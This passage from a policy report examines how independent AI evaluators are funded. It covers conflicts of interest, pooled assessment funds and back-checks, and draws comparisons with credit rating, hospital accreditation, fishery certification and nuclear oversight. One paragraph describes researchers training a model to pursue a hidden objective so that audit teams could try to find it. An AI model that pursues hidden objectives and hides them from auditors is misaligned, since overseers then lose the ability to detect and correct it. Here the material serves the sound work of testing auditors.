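The United States came close to trying assignment in a much richer industry, credit rating. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken on structured bonds, which banks build from many separate loans. Inflated ratings of these bonds had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Under the amendment, a new board with an investor majority would have assigned an agency to give each bond its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others, but it could no longer have hidden an unfavorable first opinion by shopping around.

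Critics replied that agencies with a guaranteed flow of work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might wrongly think the government had endorsed the assigned ratings. The first objection is weaker if the board gives more work to agencies whose ratings prove accurate, as the amendment allowed. This approach suits bond ratings well, because defaults eventually show which agencies were too generous.

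The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with an instruction to the SEC to study the question and then adopt the Senate's plan unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff published a study in December 2012, and the agency held a public discussion in May 2013. By then the crisis had faded and the large rating agencies had had three years to argue against the plan. The SEC never set up the board. Legislators who want AI auditors to be assigned would do better to write that into the law than to leave it to a later study.

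### An assessment fund for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most specific proposal for a pooled fund for AI assessments. Leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the organisations that assess their models. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By the proposal's figures, that was $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditor. Donors could also contribute.

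A fee tied to capital spending can grow with the industry, but it would undercharge companies that rent their computing power, because much of the rent counts as a running cost. A developer could train one of the world's most powerful models in someone else's data centre and owe very little. Basing the fee on total spending on computing, whether bought or rented, would be fairer.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve a list of methods, rotate assessors after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

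The Forum already has a research pool, the AI Safety Fund, which started with more than $10 million from those four companies and several philanthropists. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. The UK AI Security Institute runs another, the Alignment Project, with contributions from government, donors and companies including Anthropic. Both pools award research grants. A company that supports research on how to test models in general may still dislike a published report on its own model, so these pools are weak evidence of how an assessment fund would handle a conflict.

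A fund like this would protect an assessor from one angry company much better than from several companies that want the same thing. All the developers might prefer slow publication, narrow tests or assessors who are easy to work with. They could pursue these aims by shaping the list of approved methods or the definition of a qualified assessor, without influencing any single report. American tobacco companies did something similar from 1954 through a joint research body, which funded a great deal of respectable science but largely avoided the question of whether smoking caused disease.

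The small number of payers is a further weakness. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's levy, so none of them could hurt it much by leaving, even if the law allowed it. Suppose five AI developers paid $50 million, $30 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million into a voluntary fund. The largest payer could cut the budget by 42% by leaving. The fund's managers would know this when they chose that company's assessor, and p would rise again even if nobody made a threat. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but it is unclear how a voluntary fund could impose them on a member that is free to leave.

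Some of the remedies come from the Accord. Developers could sign a contract to make payments for several years, with an arbitrator to enforce it, and people from outside the industry could hold at least half the board seats. A law could make the levy compulsory, as it is for the PCAOB. The board should also have to choose among qualified assessors by lottery, or publish its reasons for departing from the lottery.

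Random assignment would achieve little with only three or four assessors, however, because each developer would meet the same ones again every few years, and the assessors would know it. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but an AI fund might have to spend part of its early budget training new assessors before random assignment made much difference.

### Back-checks when there are few developers and few experts

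Two competent people who measure emissions from the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. On their hardest questions, AI evaluators can't count on similar results and have no legal limit to apply. One team may find that a model can help with a cyberattack while another does not, because the first spent longer looking for good prompts or the developer updated the model between the tests. A gap between two AI evaluations is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than a gap between chimney readings was in Gujarat.

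There would also be few audits to check. If five developers each had two audits a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean only two back-checks a year industry-wide. An auditor with one client would have a 36% chance of being back-checked in a given year (1 − 0.8^2). After several years, a regulator still couldn't tell a lenient auditor from an unlucky one. Repeating a fifth of the work within every audit would be better.

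To make the comparison fair, the developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the model and give the second team the same access as the first. The fund or regulator would choose which tests to repeat only after the first team had submitted its report, and the second team would not see the first team's conclusions until it had written its own. A second team can easily score saved transcripts again without running the model, or check when an executive approved a release and interview the staff involved. Judgements about whether a risk is acceptable are much harder to repeat, but two separately written opinions would at least show where the experts disagree.

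Auditors can also be tested directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman for secretly changing what an inspector is supposed to monitor and seeing whether the inspector reports the change. In AI, this would mean planting a flaw in a model. Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had much more limited access to the model, did not. A planted flaw gives the test a known right answer, which ordinary evaluations lack, but an auditor who can find it may still be too timid to report a real one.

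Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Gujarat's engineering colleges were well placed to do this because they had the skills and were not competing for audits. In AI, the people best able to check one evaluator mostly work for another. If three evaluators took turns checking one another, each would have a reason to be lenient with the one that would check it the next year. Duflo and colleagues warned that even their back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. A university laboratory or government institute that did no paid audits would be closer to the Gujarat model, but it would need enough computing power and access to repeat the tests properly.

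## How today's AI evaluators are financed

Frontier AI has no pooled fund for assessments yet, so each evaluator has to find its own funding. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

The table compares six organisations, including Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and writes tests for models. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker that mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

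| Organisation | Legal form | Main sources of money | Support from AI developers | Published position on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Foundations and individuals | No fees, but free model access and tokens | Refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees and discloses conflicts it can't remove |
| AVERI | Non-profit | Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and others | Offers of free credits from five companies, and gifts from non-executive staff | States that no donor provides a majority |
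| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations, plus about 20% earned income | Computing costs for its review at OpenAI | Helped to create AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors, fees and some donations | Fees at market rates | Refuses contingent fees, and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
| Goodfire | Private company | Venture capital | An investment from Anthropic | None in its 2025 funding announcement |
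| Epoch AI | Non-profit | Coefficient Giving | Contracts with several developers | Promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access |

### Donations and free tokens

METR accepts no payment for its assessments. Consistent with this, its tax filing for 2024, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows that donations made up 99.7% of its $13.6 million income and that it earned nothing from services. It spent $8.2 million that year. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). In August 2026 METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

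METR does accept in-kind support from developers, in the form of what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of a model. METR uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. In the incentive inequality, free tokens count towards V just as future fees do. If an evaluator would otherwise spend $2 million a year on one developer's models, losing that developer's free tokens would hurt about as much as losing $2 million in donations.

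An evaluator can't buy a model that is not yet on sale, so some free access is unavoidable. But it could pay for the tokens its engineers use in everyday work, and it could publish the market value of what each developer gives it. Readers could then see how much the evaluator would lose if that developer stopped giving.

Gifts from developers' employees are harder to judge. METR used to accept them, except from senior decision-makers, and kept them below half its funding. It admitted in a fundraising post that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" (METR). It now refuses any donation made by a frontier developer's employee or at an employee's direction.

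AVERI still accepts donations from non-executive staff at AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. That may well be their motive, but many AI company employees also own shares in their employers. The risk of a conflict of interest is smaller at AVERI than it would be at METR, because AVERI doesn't issue verdicts on companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the five companies that offered AVERI free credits: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

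In an appeal for $11 million, Transluce said it hoped to grow its earned revenue into a sustainable business, with donations subsidising public-interest work when commercial incentives did not favour it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use Docent, its tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, but this may bring in little money because Docent is open-source. If AI developers become paying customers, Transluce will be assessing companies it also sells to. The appeal does not state what share of its earnings comes from developers.

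### Evaluators with investors

Apollo Research began as a non-profit project. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) attributed the change to fast-growing demand for its work, which it said a non-profit would struggle to meet. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Apollo named nine other investors but did not say whether any of them also owned shares in AI developers.

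Donors paid for much of Apollo's early work. After an earlier grant to help Apollo start up, Open Philanthropy recommended another of $2,178,700. When the company took over the non-profit's intellectual property, it paid a price set by an outside valuer so that investors did not get donor-funded research for free.

Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and well-known critic of the industry. But the other two directors could outvote him, and the announcement doesn't mention a veto.

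Apollo's new product may create a bigger conflict of interest than its investors do. The company is building software to monitor AI agents and is giving priority to businesses at the frontier of developing or using them, including some developers it evaluates. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where consulting work made the client more valuable to the auditor. The conflict rules that Apollo Research published in November 2025 do not mention product sales. Apollo could follow the example of Sarbanes-Oxley and refuse to sell the software to any developer it evaluates, but it would lose some of its most obvious customers.

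Anthropic, an AI developer, owns part of the evaluator Goodfire. It invested in Goodfire's $50 million Series A (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), which was reportedly its first investment in another start-up (PYMNTS, *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*). Menlo Ventures, which led the round, and Lightspeed, which joined it, had also invested in Anthropic. Both invested again in Goodfire in a later round that valued it at $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

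Anthropic had a good reason to invest in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, because Anthropic wants that science to advance. But Goodfire, now part-owned by OpenAI's main rival, is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. A harsh report on OpenAI could look like a favour to Anthropic, even if it were accurate. The Illinois act's ban on financial interests would probably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but it is less clear whether the ban would cover an auditor and a developer that share an investor.

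Commercial testers have similar ties. Irregular, which has tested OpenAI's models, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Accenture's income from selling Claude-based services could easily exceed any fee for evaluating the model.

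### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

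Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and several objected in January 2025. Epoch replied that its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for openness. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was withholding some of them from OpenAI as a check.

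No evidence emerged that OpenAI had cheated. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Readers in December had needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers, because this made the result hard to trust even if Epoch's staff had done the mathematics honestly.

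Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger donors and clients, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its partners. The list shows that Epoch kept working with OpenAI, including on a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. The list gives amounts for most donations but not for contracts with developers, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on developers' money.

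Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that the gains would give it more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This is a sensible hedge for a research institute, but an auditor that did the same would have a financial stake in the industry it audited.

### When the donor has a stake

Donor funding can create an indirect conflict of interest. In a hypothetical case, a donor owns $500 million of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A damaging report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual gift. Even though the donor might never complain, the evaluator's director may know about the shares and think about them before publishing.

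Family and staff ties can have the same effect without any shareholding. A foundation may also depend on a developer's goodwill, for example because it hopes to advise the company's founders on their giving. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so a grantmaker could gain a great deal from staying on good terms with them.

Rules based on employment miss some financial ties. METR's summary of its rule covers employees of frontier developers but does not mention investors or former employees who still hold shares. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. This tie is weak, since a trader may gain very little from the firm's stake. METR could still ask large donors about their holdings in the companies it assesses and publish the answers.

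Public records show that some donors to AI evaluators have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's philanthropy, has recommended grants to METR and Epoch. Schmidt Sciences, founded by Schmidt and his wife, has also funded both, and Schmidt has invested in Goodfire. The 2021 investments do not show what any of these people own today, and none of this is evidence that a donor has influenced a report.

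### Testing the allegations

The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the fullest case that these ties compromise the field. It argues that Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding and is too close to Anthropic. It makes a similar argument about Tallinn and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He disclosed the marriage publicly in 2023, when he was considering work on AI standards, and said his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. He argued that people who worked for AI companies had more direct conflicts and that discussions of standards could not exclude them either.

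The pledge is a better defense against the charge of personal greed than against that of bias. Someone who plans to give away shares still wants them to be valuable, because then more money will reach the causes they care about. The essay itself found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had affected any grant.

AI safety organizations do have some safeguards against conflicts of interest, contrary to the essay's claim. Open Philanthropy had a conflict-of-interest policy covering all its team members and published a summary. In it, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many of them have close personal ties to communities that benefit from its grants, defended those ties as a source of useful knowledge, and promised to handle conflicts openly and fairly. METR and Apollo have also published rules. The essay's complaint that no regulator requires any of this is better supported.

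Some of the essay's figures are inconsistent or wrong. It gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also values the Anthropic founders' pledge at up to $37.8 billion and calls this roughly seven times the $336 million, but it is more than 110 times as much. The essay presents METR as having moved away from the usual network of donors, but METR's own list of donors includes pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy and donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which the essay counts as part of that network.

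Epoch, which the essay does not discuss, provides better evidence of concentrated funding. It lists $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, about 96% of the total for donations with a stated value. No other donor could quickly replace that amount. Coefficient Giving has published an appeal titled "AI safety and security need more funders". Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for only about 2.5% of the same total, so Epoch could offend them without risking much of its funding.

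The essay's case about SaferAI is weaker. It says Tallinn is the main funder and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. But it doesn't say how much Tallinn donated or what share of SaferAI's budget that made up, so readers can't judge how much influence he could have. It argues that SaferAI's ratings appear rigorous and that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, but the three scores it quotes (2.2, 1.9 and about 1.7 out of 5) show only two downgrades.

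Anthropic still came first in the ratings, and a slight bias could decide a close ranking even while every score was falling. But Tallinn's wider record gives little reason to think he wants lenient ratings. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. The allegation that his money has softened SaferAI's ratings remains unproven. SaferAI could help outsiders test it by publishing the share of its budget that each donor provides and having someone without ties to Anthropic rescore a sample of companies.

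### Whether donations can pay for regular audits

One objection to relying on donors is that they can't afford the audits. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would collect $10 million to $50 million a year from each developer, or $50 million to $250 million in total from five developers. If METR spent all of its $71 million on audits at that scale, the money would last about 17 months at the low end and less than four months at the high end.

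Smaller audits would be much more affordable. AVERI's target of $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, assigning a ten-person team full-time to each of five developers would cost about $23 million a year, which METR's commitments would cover for about three years. This estimate leaves out most computing costs, but it suggests that donors could fund a modest yearly audit of every leading developer, at least for a while.

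Unstable funding is a more serious problem. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. Nine months later it had commitments many times larger. Funding can fall just as suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, a major supporter of AI safety work, shut down and left some grantees without money it had promised them. An auditor with a legal duty to report every year can't suspend its work because a donor has gone bankrupt or lost interest. It also has to keep experienced staff whom AI companies are trying to hire at very high salaries.

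In return, donations let an evaluator do work that no client would pay for. Three of the 15 model evaluation reports on a list published by METR covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Neither company was involved, so an evaluator that relied on fees would have had no client to charge. Donor funding also makes it easier to refuse a developer's terms, because the evaluator loses no revenue by turning down the work. But evaluators still need the developer's cooperation. METR took no fee for evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, yet METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

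Free evaluations also leave charities paying for a service to some of the world's richest companies. To avoid this, Apollo charges market rates. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, also charges market rates where practical, but limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. This limit is stricter than the EU's 15% threshold for auditors, which applies to each client separately. Under FAR.AI's rule, an evaluator with $10 million in annual revenue could earn at most $1 million from all for-profit developers combined. At AVERI's staffing costs, that would pay for about two people, and donors would have to fund the rest of the staff.

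## Non-profit certifiers that live on fees

FAR.AI's cap on income from developers is unusual. Many non-profits that inspect or certify companies get almost all their income from those companies' fees. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, had revenue of $222 million in 2024. Its services brought in 90.5% of that and donations 0.4%, according to ProPublica's *Joint Commission On Accreditation Of Healthcare Organizations*.

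Non-profit status removes one motive for leniency, because a non-profit has no owners who could profit from certifying a bad hospital. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this is why people trust non-profits with services whose quality they can't judge themselves. But a non-profit still has to pay salaries, and its managers usually want it to grow. Strict standards make both harder, because companies that expect to fail don't apply and companies that do fail may stop paying.

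A non-profit may also be lenient for the sake of its mission. Suppose a strict label halves the pollution from each factory that earns it, but only 5% of factories earn it. If all factories are alike, the label cuts the industry's pollution by 2.5%. A weaker label that cuts each factory's pollution by 10% and attracts 60% of factories would cut the total by 6% and bring in twelve times as many fees. The weaker label could be the right choice. But because it also raises more money, outsiders can't easily tell whether the managers chose it for the mission or for the fees, and the managers may not know themselves.

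### The Joint Commission

A US hospital has to meet federal health and safety conditions before it can treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. It can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. In 2021, 82% of participating hospitals used an accreditor. The Joint Commission had 2,922 of the 3,509 accredited hospitals, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

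The Commission has other ties to hospitals besides the accreditation fee. An affiliate that sells consulting and publications had revenue of $71.8 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) notes that accreditors' board members are often chief executives or other senior managers of hospitals that the same body accredits. Some commenters told the agency they feared that an accreditor might overlook problems at a consulting client to make its advice look effective, while others feared it might exaggerate problems to sell more advice.

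Until March 2020, CMS checked accreditors by having state inspectors re-inspect a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. In fiscal year 2019, they re-inspected 88 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and found serious deficiencies at 43. The Commission had missed at least one serious deficiency at 37 of those 43. CMS reports a disparity rate of 42%, which is 37 as a share of all 88 hospitals re-inspected. As a share of the 43 hospitals with serious deficiencies, it is 86%.

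These figures are weaker evidence against the accreditors than they appear. Some problems may have arisen between the two visits, and an accreditor that caught four out of five serious deficiencies still counted as having missed. CMS warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean poor work. There was also no control group, such as hospitals inspected by one state team and then revisited by another, to show how often inspectors disagree when no fee is involved.

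The Commission also rarely turned hospitals away. In 2021 it reported four denials from 913 hospital inspections. Its rival DNV, a commercial certification group owned by a Norwegian foundation, reported 13 from 167. DNV inspected proportionately more first-time applicants, which accreditors must reject if they find a serious deficiency. But even if every denial went to a first-time applicant, DNV would have rejected 31% of them and the Commission 11%. These figures don't suggest that the non-profit was stricter, though the numbers are small and the hospitals differed.

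### Whether accreditation helps patients

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used data on 4.2 million Medicare admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals, most of them Joint Commission clients, with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for each hospital's size and teaching status.

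| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Death within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmission within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmission within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points) narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers set because they tested several outcomes. Joint Commission hospitals did no better than those with other accreditors.

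*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), a column published by the American College of Surgeons, set out the Commission's objections that the accredited group included 216 major teaching hospitals while the state group had none, and that billing data don't show how ill each patient was. The column also calculated that a difference of 0.4 percentage points across more than three million patients would mean 12,000 fewer deaths. The first objection is reasonable, because statistical adjustment works poorly when one group has no hospitals of a given kind. But if the comparison is too flawed to show that accreditation makes no difference, it can't support the claim of 12,000 fewer deaths either.

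Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, included 15 studies that found accreditation improved patients' outcomes, five that found no effect and none that found overall harm. Some of the wider literature comes from the accreditor itself. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) had five authors, four of whom worked at the Joint Commission. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared large hospitals accredited by the Commission with those accredited by DNV and found a significant difference on only one of 24 measures, about as many as chance alone would be expected to produce.

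Patient outcomes are an indirect test of leniency, because a strict inspector who checks the wrong things won't save many lives. But they suggest that the choice between a non-profit, a commercial accreditor and a state inspector affects patients less than you would expect from the arguments about independence.

### What CMS changed

CMS began investigating accreditors' conflicts of interest after a *Wall Street Journal* article in 2017. It finished a rule in June 2026 that takes effect a year later. Accreditors must use Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard, and their staff may not take part in inspecting a hospital they have ties to. CMS (2026) also bars accreditors from selling a hospital a mock inspection before its first real one or in the 12 months before a renewal. Accreditation can last three years, so an accreditor could still sell a mock inspection during about the first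 two.

The rule also requires inspectors to arrive unannounced. In a memo to state agencies, CMS (2026) complained that some accreditors had warned hospitals of visits or let them choose periods when no inspector would come. The hospitals' trade association had asked in its comments on the draft rule to keep a few such dates and to get notice on the day of a visit (AHA, 2024). A paying customer can expect small favours like these, but a hospital under state inspection would be less likely to get them.

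One change may make accreditors less accountable. According to ASHE, a society of hospital engineers, the rule phases out the repeat inspections. State inspectors will instead watch accreditors during their inspections, which the AHA also wanted. This is less trouble for hospitals and avoids disputes over what changed between visits. But accreditors will know when they are being watched, whereas auditors in Gujarat never knew which visits the colleges would repeat.

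CMS would also struggle to punish the Joint Commission severely. CMS (2025) renewed the Commission's approval as a hospital accreditor despite the results of the repeat inspections. Withdrawing it would have left almost 3,000 hospitals looking for another accreditor or a state inspector. The Commission also dropped 400 hospital requirements in 2023 and 714 in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. It says it is removing outdated standards, which may well be true, but a shorter list also makes the Commission more attractive to hospitals that could choose another accreditor.

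### The Marine Stewardship Council

A common remedy for a certifier's conflict of interest is to have one body write the standard and another apply it. The Marine Stewardship Council, founded by the environmental group WWF and the food company Unilever in 1997, works this way. It writes a standard for sustainable fishing, and each fishery hires and pays an outside certifier to check whether it meets the standard. Companies pay the Council royalties to sell fish under its blue label, and these royalties make up most of its income.

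The Council therefore earns nothing directly from a certifier's verdict, but it does earn more when more fish carries the label. At a hypothetical royalty of 0.5%, a fishery that sells $200 million of labelled fish a year would bring the Council $1 million. The certifiers have the usual conflict of interest because the fisheries they assess pay them, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) points out that this conflict extends to the annual audits after certification. Separating standard-setting from assessment also made it possible for fisheries to shop for a lenient certifier, which they could not do if the Council did all the assessments itself.

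Outsiders can object to a certification. Filing an objection cost up to £15,000 until 2010, when the Council lowered the maximum to £5,000. An independent adjudicator, a lawyer rather than a scientist, then examines how the certifier reached its decision but doesn't reassess the fishery.

Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, examined all 19 objections from the Council's first 15 years. Only one, against a Faroese mackerel fishery, had stopped a certification. They concluded that the Council's principles are "too lenient and discretionary" and that the label may mislead consumers. According to WholeFoods Magazine, the disputed fisheries made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of certified seafood by weight. So on average they each produced about four times as much seafood as the other certified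 fisheries, and were worth much more to the Council in royalties.

The Council's scientists replied in the same journal that objections improve assessments even when the fishery still passes. This is fair, because a certifier can respond to an objection by attaching stricter conditions to the certificate. Christian and colleagues were not neutral either, since some worked for campaigning groups, including Greenpeace USA and Oceana. A success rate of one in 19 could mean that the adjudicators were too deferential or that most objections were weak. Scientists paid by neither side could help settle this by reassessing a random sample of certified fisheries.

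The objections process is still better than what most certifiers offer, but outsiders must pay to challenge a decision that benefits both the certifier and the Council.

### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) used to both define what counted as a credible corporate target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and charge companies to check whether their targets qualified. ESM Magazine reported concerns that this created a conflict of interest. In September 2023, SBTi announced in *Corporate climate action gets a boost with upgrade to target validation* that it would move the checking into a separate company.

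The bigger controversy came seven months later, in April 2024, when the SBTi's board announced that it would let companies use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, towards their targets for emissions from suppliers and customers. Those emissions are often most of a company's total and the hardest part to cut, so credits would have made the targets much easier to meet. A carbon credit represents a reduction in emissions somewhere else, and many scientists doubt that all the promised reductions happen.

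Staff protested that the board had bypassed the normal process for changing the standard. They called for the board to withdraw the statement and for the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, to resign. Within days the board said the existing standard had not changed. In July Amaral announced that he was leaving for personal reasons.

It is unclear how much fees influenced the decision. Easier targets would have brought in more paying companies, but some climate groups sincerely believed that credits would direct money to useful projects. The Bezos Earth Fund, a major donor to the SBTi, also supported carbon markets, though no public evidence shows that it dictated the decision. The SBTi could also be strict with the companies that paid it. A month before the dispute, it had marked more than 200 companies, including some very large ones, as having missed the deadline to submit the targets they had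 promised.

The planned separation would not have prevented the dispute, which was about what the standard should say, because the board still controlled the standard. The separation is also incomplete because the standard-setter owns all of the checking company, which SBTi's *Validation services* describes as legally distinct and independent in its operations. A checker in a separate company may find it easier to refuse a colleague's request to bend a rule for a client. But the parent still gains when the subsidiary sells more validations, and a weaker standard would help sell them. A cleaner separation would give the two bodies different owners and fund the standard-setter from a source that doesn't grow with the number of companies that pass.

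The staff protest may have done more than the corporate structure to protect the standard. The initiative then spent two years revising it, with several rounds of consultation, and published the new standard on 11 June 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026), an outside assessment, calls the result "a mature framework for corporate climate target setting".

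### INPO, a strict body that its members fund

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a reputation for being tough, although its ties to the companies it inspects make it look like the most compromised of these bodies. US nuclear plant operators created it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they pay for it and oversee it. Its inspectors, many of them experienced plant operators, visit each plant periodically and monitor its performance between visits. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh spent more than a year at INPO on loan from a utility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, so he is not a disinterested witness.

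INPO is this tough mainly because operators suffer from one another's mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every US operator has to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe over $1.5 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. Suppose lenient inspections saved this company $1 million a year but raised the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point. Its expected loss would rise by about $15 million a year, so it should want INPO to be strict with everyone else. An accident could also turn the public against all nuclear power, as happened in Germany after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

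Operators also can't easily leave. Membership is legally voluntary, but Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's chief executive presents plants' ratings privately to the heads of the member companies, so a poorly run plant embarrasses the head of its company in front of the others.

The third support is a regulator that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and senior executives soon left. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chair said the body would have to supplement strong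 federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO's reputation for making plants safer is stronger than the evidence for it. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules after that accident and operators gained decades of experience. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't check how strict it is.

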